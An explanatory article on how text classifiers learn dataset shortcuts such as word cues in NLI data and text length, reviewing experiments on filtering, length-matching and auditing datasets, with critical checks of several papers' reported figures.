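# Removing dataset shortcuts from text classifiers by filtering examples and rewriting text with masked language models

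## What is a dataset artefact, and why does a classifier learn it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or ordinary or catastrophic for an insurance claim. Developers train it on labelled texts, adjusting the program until its outputs match the labels. Because training uses only these examples, the classifier can learn any pattern that separates the labels, including an accidental one. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, describe such a case from their work on early warnings of costly insurance claims. The files of costly claims differ in length from those of ordinary claims, and their classifiers learned to use this difference. A classifier that relies on length looks accurate only as long as the difference holds.

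### Pretrained models and hidden words

Most classifiers in this field start as a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one such model, BERT, on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BERT is a masked language model, meaning it learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Training picks 15 per cent of the positions in each text at random, hides most of them behind a marker and adjusts the network to predict the original words.

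When the last word of "my dog is hairy" is hidden, BERT receives "my dog is [MASK]" and assigns a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. Training raises the probability of "hairy", although "hungry" would fit just as well. Many other language models predict each word only from the words before it, but a masked model also uses the words after the gap, so it can insert or replace words in the middle of a text.

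To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer, which converts the network's summary of a text into a score for each label, and continues training on labelled examples. This second stage, called fine-tuning, adjusts every parameter in the network but takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be replicated in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. RoBERTa, used in many of the later experiments, is a masked language model with the same design as BERT but a revised training procedure.

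### The task behind much of the evidence

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, the hypothesis. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates the task with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The label is entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool, neutral if it describes two girls playing basketball, and contradiction if it describes two women swimming in the pool. The hypothesis is the same in all three cases, so the label should not be predictable from it alone.

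The first large collection of such pairs was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) took photo captions as premises and asked about 2,500 online workers to write three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more people chose a label without knowing the writer's, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98 per cent of these pairs. The labels are mostly sound, so wrong labels don't explain the problems that researchers later found in SNLI.

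Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed with MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. The writing instructions stayed much the same. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test uses those five, and the "mismatched" test uses the other five.

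### Artefact, cue and shortcut

In SNLI's training data, the word "nobody" occurs in 2,368 pairs labelled contradiction and in 13 pairs with other labels (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*). The task doesn't require this imbalance, since "Nobody is outside" follows from some premises and contradicts others.

A dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected or labelled the data rather than from the task. In the example, the artefact is the concentration of "nobody" in one class. A cue is a feature of the text, here the word "nobody", that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that uses a cue in place of the task, such as answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears. A dataset can contain an artefact that a given model never exploits, so finding an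 artefact does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut. Papers use these terms less strictly. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as names for much the same phenomenon.

In 2018, three groups showed how well such cues predict the label by training classifiers on hypotheses alone, with the premises removed. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf classifier that treats text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network on ten datasets, and Tsuchiya used little more than word counts. The last column below gives the score for always choosing the most common label. SICK is a smaller NLI dataset whose sentences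 come from applying hand-written rules to existing captions and similar text.

| Study | Test data | Accuracy from hypothesis alone (%) | Commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MultiNLI, matched | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3 | 35.2 |
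| Tsuchiya | SICK | 56.7 | 56.7 |

A classifier that scores well without the premise has not always learned an artefact. One of the ten datasets covers properties of the participants in an event, so a classifier can guess that "experts were sentient" is true and "the campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues count this as knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of how the data was collected. That explanation is weak for SNLI, because the words that give away the label have little to do with the facts.

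The classifiers in these results received only the hypothesis, but models that receive both sentences appear to use the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4 per cent on the first part and 72.7 per cent on the second, though some of that gap may reflect harder examples in the second part. Tsuchiya tested this more directly by taking two networks trained on full pairs and replacing every word of the premise with a blank symbol. On the test examples that could be solved using word counts alone, one network still got 66 per cent right, while always giving the most common label would have scored about 37 per cent.

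### Where artefacts come from

SNLI's artefacts come from the habits of the people who wrote it. Workers had to write three sentences for each of many captions, so they found quick ways to do it. They could contradict a caption about any activity by saying that the person was "sleeping", or contradict a photo of a dog by writing about a "cat". For a neutral sentence, they could add a purpose or a detail that the caption left open, such as "tall" or "first". For an entailed sentence, they could replace the dog with an "animal" and the beach with "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues found all these words among the strongest predictors of their classes, and suspect that the instructions helped prompt some of them. The example in the instructions turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors".

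The same habits also affected the length of hypotheses. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine words, while 60 per cent of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers wrote many of them by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent in the other two classes.

Tsuchiya suggests that SNLI differs from SICK, where the hypothesis alone gave no advantage, because people wrote SNLI's hypotheses. The comparison has two weaknesses. SICK has 4,500 training pairs and SNLI about 550,000, so the classifier had far less data from which to learn a cue, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap did predict SICK's labels. Across their ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues saw the largest relative gains where people had written the hypotheses, but the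 gains did not consistently follow the method of construction. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports poor hypothesis-only results on data collected by having writers try to fool a model. In the later rounds, though, a RoBERTa model given both the premise and the hypothesis did little better, so the poor results may partly reflect how difficult the examples are.

Language models also write formulaic examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three language models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. BERT classifiers given only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96 per cent accuracy on the machine-written sets, against 72 per cent on the human-written one. The training set generated with GPT-4 has about 134,000 pairs and contains "swimming in a pool" more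 than 10,000 times.

Artefacts also arise without a writer introducing them, when the classes come from different sources. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more cases than others. The insurance files are another example, since nobody deliberately made them long or short.

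Selection is a third origin, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give it a simple mathematical form. Suppose there are two labels, and that in an unbiased population a given word, say "amazing", occurs equally often with each. A collector goes through examples and, on meeting "amazing" with a negative label, throws the example out with probability *r*. Among the examples with "amazing" that survive, the share with a positive label is

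(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − *r*)/2) = 1/(2 − *r*).

The share is one half when *r* = 0 and two thirds when *r* = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as *r* does. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way only brings the observed share closer to the wrong value. It also makes the imbalance easier to detect with a measure such as the z-statistic, which scales the departure from an even split by sample size.

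Gardner and colleagues conclude from this that no single word should predict the label in any task that requires understanding language, so every such correlation is spurious. Many people, though, would say that "amazing" is a fair reason to expect a positive review. The disagreement comes from different purposes. A company sorting its reviews can benefit from the correlation, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, but a researcher testing whether a model follows negation or sarcasm has to remove it. Serrano and colleagues apply the strict view only to NLI and duplicate-question detection, where few would dispute it.

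### Why training rewards the cue and testing misses it

Standard training adjusts a model to lower its average loss on the training examples. The usual loss for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives equal probability to each of the three NLI labels has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. If it learns only how often "nobody" goes with each label, its average loss on the 2,381 examples with that word drops to about 0.04, without any use of the premise. Because so little loss remains, further training on those examples does almost nothing to teach the model how the two sentences relate.

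Models also tend to learn cues first. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that standard training favours simple features and that models pick them up early. In one reading comprehension study, models learned the shortcut within the first few training iterations, and this affected what they learned afterwards.

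Models are usually checked on a held-out test set, a portion of the data not used in training. This can detect memorised examples but not a shortcut, because the held-out data comes from the same collection and contains the same artefact. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a small network is trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were moved elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

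Test data is in-distribution if it shares the training data's patterns, including the cues, and out-of-distribution if it does not. To expose a shortcut, a test has to break the link between the cue and the label, and a change of topic alone is not enough. MultiNLI's mismatched test set has genres that the training data lacks, yet the hypothesis-only classifier lost less than two points on it, because workers had written those hypotheses under much the same instructions.

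### Two remedies in the data, and others in the training

If the fault lies in the training examples, one can change them instead of the model. Filtering deletes examples whose features reveal the label. For instance, when long texts are mostly negative and short ones mostly positive, it keeps only texts of lengths that both classes share. Rewriting adds new examples, called rewrites. It masks words in an existing text or inserts masks between them, then has a masked language model fill the masks, so "my dog is hairy" might become "my old dog is hairy". The rewrite keeps the original's label, which is safe only if the new words do not change what the label depends on. Baillargeon and Lamontagne tried both methods against the length shortcut, on the same two collections of reviews.

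Other remedies change the training objective. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to recover the cue from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. Other methods use a deliberately limited model to find the examples that can be solved using a cue. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) trains the limited model on hypotheses alone and divides each example's weight in the loss by roughly that model's confidence raised to the power 1.5. An example with a confidence of 95 per cent then counts about a fifth as much as one with a confidence of one third, which is chance level for three labels.

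## How can one tell that a classifier is using length?

Ordinary held-out data shares the training data's cues, so a test for a length shortcut needs texts whose length suggests the wrong class. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022, revised 2024) built such tests for four public datasets. Length predicts the label poorly in those datasets, so they created a length bias by deleting examples, then compared models trained with and without that bias.

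### Making length give the answer

Two of the datasets contain reviews labelled positive or negative, 3.6 million from Amazon and about 500,000 from Yelp. The third is MultiNLI (MNLI). The fourth, QNLI, has 116,000 pairs of a question and a possible answer, labelled as entailment or not. Baillargeon and Lamontagne measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. They cut texts off after 512 tokens because RoBERTa accepts no more than that.

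For the reviews, the threshold was the length at which a classifier that knows only a text's length does best, which was 92 tokens for Amazon and 127 for Yelp. Negative reviews above the threshold and positive ones below it stayed in the training data, and the rest were deleted. For QNLI, the threshold was the median of 48 tokens, with entailment kept below it and non-entailment above. MNLI has three classes and needed two thresholds, leaving entailment pairs of up to 31 tokens, neutral pairs of 32 to 45, and contradictions of more than 45.

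The remaining texts are real examples with their original labels, so a model could still learn sentiment or inference from them, but it can now predict every label from length alone.

The authors then split each test set in two. The gap test keeps the examples that follow the training rule, such as long negative reviews and short positive ones. The reverse test holds all the others, such as short negative reviews and long positive ones. A model that relies on content should score about the same on both, while a model that relies on length should do very well on the first and very badly on the second. These are the results for RoBERTa:

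| Dataset | Training data | Original test (%) | Gap test (%) | Reverse test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | unaltered | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Amazon | altered | 53.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Yelp | unaltered | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Yelp | altered | 56.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | unaltered | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| MNLI | altered | 34.1 | 100.0 | 13.3 |
| QNLI | unaltered | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| QNLI | altered | 46.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

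With unaltered training data, the gap and reverse scores never differ by more than 1.2 points, so neither test is much harder than the other. With altered data, the model gets every gap example right and, on three datasets, every reverse example wrong. Guessing would get about half of the reverse reviews right, so a model that scores zero must be following the length rule every time, even when the words suggest the other label.

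The 53.4 per cent on the original Amazon test is therefore just the share of test reviews that follow the length rule. Even the best length threshold is barely more accurate than chance on ordinary Amazon reviews and reaches only 56 per cent on Yelp, so the models trained on unaltered data could gain little accuracy by using length.

The MNLI figures are not quite consistent. If length and label are nearly unrelated in the unaltered data, about a third of the test pairs should fall in the gap test. A gap score of 100 per cent and a reverse score of 13.3 per cent would then give about 42 per cent overall, not 34.1. A reverse score of about 1 per cent would match the overall figure, so the model may have relied on length even more than the published reverse score suggests.

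### When the classes partly overlap

Real classes seldom separate so cleanly, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment with two limits instead of one. For one version of the Yelp data, they kept positive reviews of fewer than 230 tokens and negative reviews of more than 90. A review of between 90 and 230 tokens can then belong to either class, and length reveals the label only outside that range. The length overlap, which is the share of training examples in the range common to both classes, is 50 per cent in this version.

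| Training data | Length overlap (%) | Original test (%) | Gap test (%) | Reverse test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, unaltered | 92 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Amazon | 80 | 88 | 97 | 77 |
| Amazon | 50 | 70 | 98 | 38 |
| Amazon | 25 | 60 | 99 | 15 |
| Amazon | 0 | 53 | 100 | 0 |
| Yelp, unaltered | 88 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Yelp | 80 | 94 | 99 | 89 |
| Yelp | 50 | 75 | 99 | 43 |
| Yelp | 25 | 64 | 100 | 19 |
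| Yelp | 0 | 56 | 100 | 0 |

A classifier can learn the length shortcut even when the classes partly overlap in length. At 80 per cent overlap, length determines the label for only a fifth of the training examples, yet accuracy on the Amazon reverse test drops by 17 points. The paper describes the decline as almost linear, but on Amazon it is steeper at the start. Accuracy falls by 56 points as overlap goes from 92 to 50 per cent, and by another 38 as it goes from 50 to zero. The gap score keeps rising as overlap shrinks, so someone who tested only on reviews with the same bias would think the model was improving.

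Baillargeon and Lamontagne recommend overlap as a simple estimate of how serious the problem is in a dataset. They give no formula for it, and the figure of 92 per cent for unaltered Amazon data is hard to reconcile with a plain count of examples in a shared range, since both classes run from very short texts to the 512-token limit. Their measure probably also reflects how many examples each class has at each length. This matters because two classes can cover the same range while one consists mostly of short texts and the other mostly of long ones. The accuracy of a classifier given only the length is easier to interpret.

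### Which parts of a model learn length, and which models

One experiment trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on fully separated data to find out where the learning happens. The embedding layer turns each token and its position into a list of numbers. The encoder, a stack of 12 layers, combines these lists into a summary of the text. The classification head is the output layer added for fine-tuning.

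| Part trained | Original test (%) | Gap test (%) | Reverse test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| Encoder | 56 | 100 | 0 |
| Classification head | 77 | 98 | 51 |

Training only the encoder reproduces the whole effect. Training only the head is more informative, because the head can use only what is in the encoder's summary. The 47-point gap between the two tests for the head-only model implies that pretraining had put information about length in that summary before the model was trained on biased data. Unlike the model with a trained encoder, the head-only model also still used the content to some extent.

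The paper describes it as surprising that the embedding layer learned nothing about length, since that layer encodes positions. But that model did not learn sentiment either, so the training may have failed. The result does not rule out a role for position information.

A larger RoBERTa, Electra (which is pretrained on a task other than masked language modelling) and BigBird (which accepts longer texts) all behaved like the base version of RoBERTa when trained on the altered Yelp data. Each scored 100 per cent on the gap test and close to zero on the reverse test, so neither more parameters nor a longer input limit helped.

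Every figure so far comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance, but a drop from 94 per cent to zero is not. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this independently, with three runs per result and a weaker bias. They took film descriptions labelled thriller or romance, left out the medium-length ones, and arranged the rest so that most romances were long and most thrillers short. This pattern held for 70 per cent of examples in one half of the training data and 90 per cent in the other. They trained only the output layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Accuracy was 79 per cent on data with the same pattern and 21 per cent on short romances and long thrillers, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

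The effect was smaller for news articles on four topics. When Grunenwald and colleagues tied each topic to its own length range, accuracy fell from 93 per cent to 76 per cent on test articles from the wrong ranges. Topic words, such as the names of sports, probably make the articles easy to classify by content, so a classifier gains less from using length. It gains more when some labels are wrong, because content is then a less reliable guide. In tuning runs on the film descriptions, accuracy under reversed lengths was 54 per cent with clean training labels and 20 per cent when a fifth of them were wrong. The main result of 21 per cent is close to the second figure, so wrong labels may have contributed to it.

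### Length bias that nobody put there

All these experiments used a length bias that researchers created, and there is less evidence from natural data. Baillargeon and Lamontagne encountered the problem in their insurance claims but publish no figures for them. They report that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, did not solve it there, although it had kept an older type of network from using length in their earlier work. They believe that most public datasets are free of the problem and that private ones, in fields such as medicine and insurance, are more at risk. This is difficult to confirm because outsiders cannot check private data.

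In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) argue that recent neural essay scoring systems may be influenced by the correlation between length and score in a standard dataset. The bias may lie in the labels themselves. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020) found that length affected the scores given by highly trained human raters beyond what the writers' language proficiency explained. A model that rewards length is then reproducing its labels, so a test against the same raters' scores will not count this as an error.

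Not every scoring system responds to length. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested one built on a large language model by lengthening responses without adding content. Adding a paraphrase of the question's scenario made responses 77 per cent longer but left the average score unchanged, and repeating the whole response lowered the average slightly.

The clearest natural case of a fine-tuned classifier using length is a fake-news detector. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) fine-tuned BERT on a corpus in which 72 per cent of the real articles but only 45 per cent of the fake ones reached the 512-token limit. On equal numbers of each, labelling articles real only if they reached the limit would be about 64 per cent accurate. The detector was 92 per cent accurate, so it had clearly learned more than this rule. Yet when Pal and Tople removed sentences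 from 100 real and 100 fake articles, its accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 12 per cent on the real ones and rose to 100 per cent on the fake ones.

However, shortening an article also removes evidence other than its length. The detector might have learned to classify articles with certain features of professional reporting as real and all others as fake, which would produce the same result without any use of length. The unequal lengths in the training data make a length shortcut more likely, but this experiment cannot rule out the other explanation.

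Detectors of AI-written text raise the same difficulty. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) found that human texts were longer on average than machine texts in three benchmarks. In one of them, the averages were 695 and 575 words. On another benchmark, the human texts that their detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it recognised correctly averaged 421. The medians were much closer, at 171 and 212 words, so the evidence for a length shortcut is weaker than the averages suggest. Pudasaini and colleagues attribute the errors partly to short texts containing too little evidence. Their detector also worked from a list of measured features that included word count, so the result is only indirect evidence about models like RoBERTa, which have to infer length from the text.

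Sometimes length is a legitimate clue. In the arbitration documents studied in *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025), the median expert opinion is 38.8 pages long, while the median document in the class "Other" is one page. The legal experts who advised the project thought length could be a good way to tell the 18 classes apart. If expert opinions will always be long, there is little harm in a classifier using their length.

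### A disputed case in Urdu fake news

In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of RoBERTa on Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of 10,083 Urdu news articles in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. The model did well on held-out articles from the same corpus. On a second corpus, Notri-Fact, where both classes average 160 to 170 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake, although only about half were. Haroon concludes that the model had learned to label long articles as fake.

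The headline macro F1 of 0.005 cannot be right. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, with recall, the share of that class that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over the classes. If half the articles are fake and a model labels nearly all of them fake, its F1 is about 0.67 for the fake class and almost zero for the real class, so its macro F1 is about 0.33. The precision of 0.250 and recall of 0.501 that Haroon reports for the same run also give a macro F1 of about 0.33. The reported 0.005 matches the F1 for the real class alone.

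This error also affects Haroon's argument that a score so far below chance is possible only if the model has learned a single rule unrelated to meaning. Any model that gives every text the same label, for whatever reason, scores 0.33 on balanced data. Besides length, the two corpora differ in topic. Political vocabulary dominates the first, while cricket and entertainment are prominent in the second. The fake articles in the first came from fact-checking sites and social media captions, and the real ones from newspapers and news channels.

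Haroon's control experiment gives the length explanation little support. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words before training lowered F1 on that corpus only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model evidently did not need the full difference in length to do well. It could still have used length, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words and would remain shorter than the truncated fake ones. A stronger experiment would match the lengths of the two classes, retrain the model and test it on Notri-Fact. Haroon did not test even the 50-word model there.

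The average lengths may also exaggerate the difference. Across all of Ax-to-Grind, the mean is 96 tokens but the median is 39, so a small number of very long articles raises the mean.

The same study contains failures that length explains poorly. A model trained on WELFake, an English fake-news corpus, also gave nearly every article in another corpus the same label. Haroon points to the longer fake articles in WELFake, but the model received only the first 256 tokens of articles that average 1,127, so it never saw much of that difference. A model trained to detect irony in tweets reportedly gave nearly every forum post the same label too. Ironic and ordinary tweets both average about 14 words, so the model had no obvious length cue to learn. But Haroon gives conflicting accounts of that run, describing repeated failures of this kind in one passage and, in another, a technical error that prevented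 the run from finishing.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows how a fake-news classifier can fail on new data even when length is not a strong cue. Verma examined ISOT, a corpus Haroon also used, in which the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from sites flagged by fact-checkers. Average lengths are close, at 396 and 437 words. Verma's main classifiers also adjusted for document length and still reached an F1 of about 0.99 on held-out articles. On short political claims from a different dataset, they ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance. The models had mostly learned house style, such as "said" and weekday names in Reuters copy, or "video" and "featured image" on the flagged sites. Poor transfer is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not show which cue the classifier uses.

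### How to audit a dataset for length

An audit should establish separately whether length predicts the label and whether the trained model uses length. The following steps do this, in order of the effort they take.

1. Count tokens with the model's own tokeniser, after cutting texts at its input limit. Compare the full distribution of lengths in each class, including medians and the share of texts at the limit. Averages alone can mislead, as they may in the Urdu corpus.

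2. Train a classifier on length alone and compare its held-out accuracy with that of always choosing the commonest label. A result like the 53 per cent on Amazon leaves little for a model to exploit. If length predicts the label well, ask someone who knows the field whether that relation will hold wherever the classifier is used.

3. Split the held-out data into a gap test and a reverse test, using the best length threshold from the training data, and score the trained model on both. Repeat the training with several random seeds. A large gap that persists across runs points to a length shortcut. If the classes barely overlap, the reverse test will be too small to trust, and the audit needs new examples of the missing kind, such as short files on costly claims.

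4. Change the length of individual texts while keeping their meaning. Add neutral or repeated material to some and trim redundant passages from others, then count how often the prediction changes. Doing both helps, because trimming can remove evidence and padding can make a text look odd.

5. Retrain and test within narrow bands of length. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) did this for a classifier of writing style, fitting it separately to each quarter of the texts by length. Accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 per cent, so length was not doing most of the work. If accuracy collapses within the bands, length probably was, provided that each band has enough training examples.

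6. Check for other cues before blaming length for whatever failures remain. Verma trained a classifier on the subject label attached to each ISOT article, without any of the text, and it scored a perfect 1.000.

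## Does deleting the examples that give length away work?

When the lengths of some training examples reveal their labels, the simplest fix is to delete those examples. Baillargeon and Lamontagne did this with the review datasets they had biased, and accuracy recovered almost completely. But they had created the bias in a way that made it unusually easy to remove.

### The length-range filter

The filter keeps only texts whose length falls in the range that both classes share. In the Yelp data with 50 per cent overlap, it keeps reviews of 90 to 230 tokens and deletes the shorter ones, all positive, and the longer ones, all negative. Baillargeon and Lamontagne then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the remaining reviews and tested it on the original test set, which has reviews of every length.

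| Dataset | Overlap before filtering (%) | Shared range (tokens) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80 | 40–200 | 87.7 | 95.4 |
| Amazon | 50 | 60–125 | 70.3 | 95.2 |
| Amazon | 25 | 70–85 | 60.0 | 94.7 |
| Amazon | 0 | none | 53.2 | no data left |
| Yelp | 80 | 30–360 | 94.4 | 98.1 |
| Yelp | 50 | 90–230 | 74.6 | 97.8 |
| Yelp | 25 | 100–150 | 64.5 | 97.5 |
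| Yelp | 0 | none | 56.0 | no data left |

Models trained on the original datasets scored 94.7 per cent on Amazon and 97.6 per cent on Yelp, so filtering barely lowered the scores. The most surprising result is for Amazon at 25 per cent overlap, where a model trained only on reviews of 70 to 85 tokens classified reviews of up to 512 tokens as well as a model trained on all lengths.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne did not run the gap and reverse tests on the filtered models, but the models' overall accuracy limits how much they can still rely on the shortcut. About 53 per cent of the Amazon test reviews follow the length rule. Even if the weakest filtered model classified all of those correctly, it must have classified about 89 per cent of the reviews that break the rule correctly to reach 94.7 per cent overall. The same calculation for Yelp gives 94 per cent.

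### Why this is a best case

The original Yelp reviews had almost no length bias, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne created one by deleting only reviews outside the shared range. The filter keeps only reviews inside that range, so its output is the same as the original dataset cut down to reviews of 90 to 230 tokens. The experiment shows that a slice of clean data is enough to train a good sentiment classifier, but not that the filter can clean data that is biased throughout.

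The datasets were also very large. The paper gives no counts after filtering, but if half of Amazon's 3.6 million reviews passed the first filter and a quarter of those lay in the shared range, roughly 450,000 remained. For Yelp, the same estimate would be roughly 60,000. Baillargeon and Lamontagne credit pretraining for the good results with less data, which is plausible, but few private datasets would have this much left after filtering.

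Natural data rarely has such sharp limits. Costly insurance claims may tend to have longer files even though both costly and ordinary claims occur at almost every length. The shared range then covers nearly the whole dataset, so the filter deletes very little and the bias remains. The range also depends on the most extreme examples, so one exceptionally long file on an ordinary claim could stop the filter from deleting any of the long files on costly claims.

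### Matching by length bins

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts in each of two classes, and both classes contain short and long texts.

| Length | Class A | Class B | Kept from each class after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Long | 400 | 600 | 400 |

Both classes cover the same range of lengths, so the length-range filter changes nothing. A classifier that labels every short text A and every long text B is still right for 1,200 of the 2,000 texts, or 60 per cent. Matching by bins fixes this by keeping equal numbers of texts from each class in each bin. Keeping 400 per class in each bin removes 400 texts and lowers the length rule's accuracy to 50 per cent.

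The cost follows directly from how well length predicts the label. Let *p* be the accuracy of the best rule that knows only a text's bin. This rule picks the larger class in each bin, so the smaller classes together make up a share 1 − *p* of the data. Matching keeps those texts and an equal number from the larger classes, so the share of the data that survives is

2(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.6, matching keeps 80 per cent of the data, as in the example. At 0.9 it keeps 20 per cent, and at 1 it keeps nothing, as happened at zero overlap. Datasets that most need matching therefore lose the most data.

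Wide bins can also hide length differences between the classes, for example if the "short" texts in class A are mostly shorter than those in class B. Narrower bins reduce these differences, but splitting a bin can only raise *p* or leave it unchanged, so narrower bins tend to require deleting more data. Even small differences may matter. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), Llama 3 was given 16 labelled examples in its prompt and still picked up a length bias when the gap between the classes' average lengths was reduced.

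### Tests on naturally biased data

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, matched a dataset of question pairs from Quora on a length cue. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the cue is the difference between their lengths divided by the length of the shorter one. They divided the pairs into four groups by this measure. In the test set, 41 per cent of pairs in the group with the smallest differences were duplicates, compared with 24 per cent in the group with the largest.

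They deleted pairs until duplicates made up 37 per cent of every group, the average for the whole set. This removed the cue without requiring equal numbers of both labels, and cut the test set from 40,430 pairs to 34,830. They filtered the training data the same way and retrained BERT and three older neural networks.

| Model | Original test, before → after (%) | Matched test, before → after (%) |
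|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5 → 84.9 | 82.6 → 84.2 |
| BiMPM | 81.5 → 81.4 | 80.9 → 81.1 |
| ESIM | 82.2 → 81.7 | 81.4 → 81.2 |
| MatchPyramid | 70.2 → 76.5 | 68.7 → 76.0 |

Before retraining, the models scored between 0.6 and 1.5 points lower on the matched test, so they had gained only a little from the length cue. After retraining, this gap shrank for all four models, as it should if matching works. MatchPyramid gained more than six points on both tests. Removing a cue that had added at most 1.5 points to its score can't explain a gain that large, so much of it probably has another cause, such as variation between training runs.

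Matching had greater drawbacks in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and learn from pairs in which one answer was preferred to the other. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted such pairs into bins 10 tokens wide by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was than the rejected one. They then deleted pairs so that, for example, the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. They did this for human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). The correlations below are between the length and score of answers to the same prompt.

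| Data | Always choosing the longer answer (%) | Accuracy, before → after matching (%) | Correlation with length, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 61.5 → 52.6 | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 70.0 → 61.9 | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 80.0 → 73.1 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack, matching removed the preference for long answers but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Some loss is expected if people also preferred longer answers in the test pairs, because length then helps predict their choices. But on WebGPT, the matched model was barely better than guessing, so it had learned little about people's other preferences. On RLCD, the model still gave longer answers higher scores after matching, so equal counts in each bin don't guarantee that a model's scores won't depend on length.

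Developers have nevertheless used the method. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe matching by bins to train a commercial chatbot's reward model on 221,866 comparisons. They state that finer bins reduce the bias more, but publish no comparison with a model trained without matching. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) takes a milder approach, balancing pairs only by which answer is longer, not by how much, and adding a length penalty during training.

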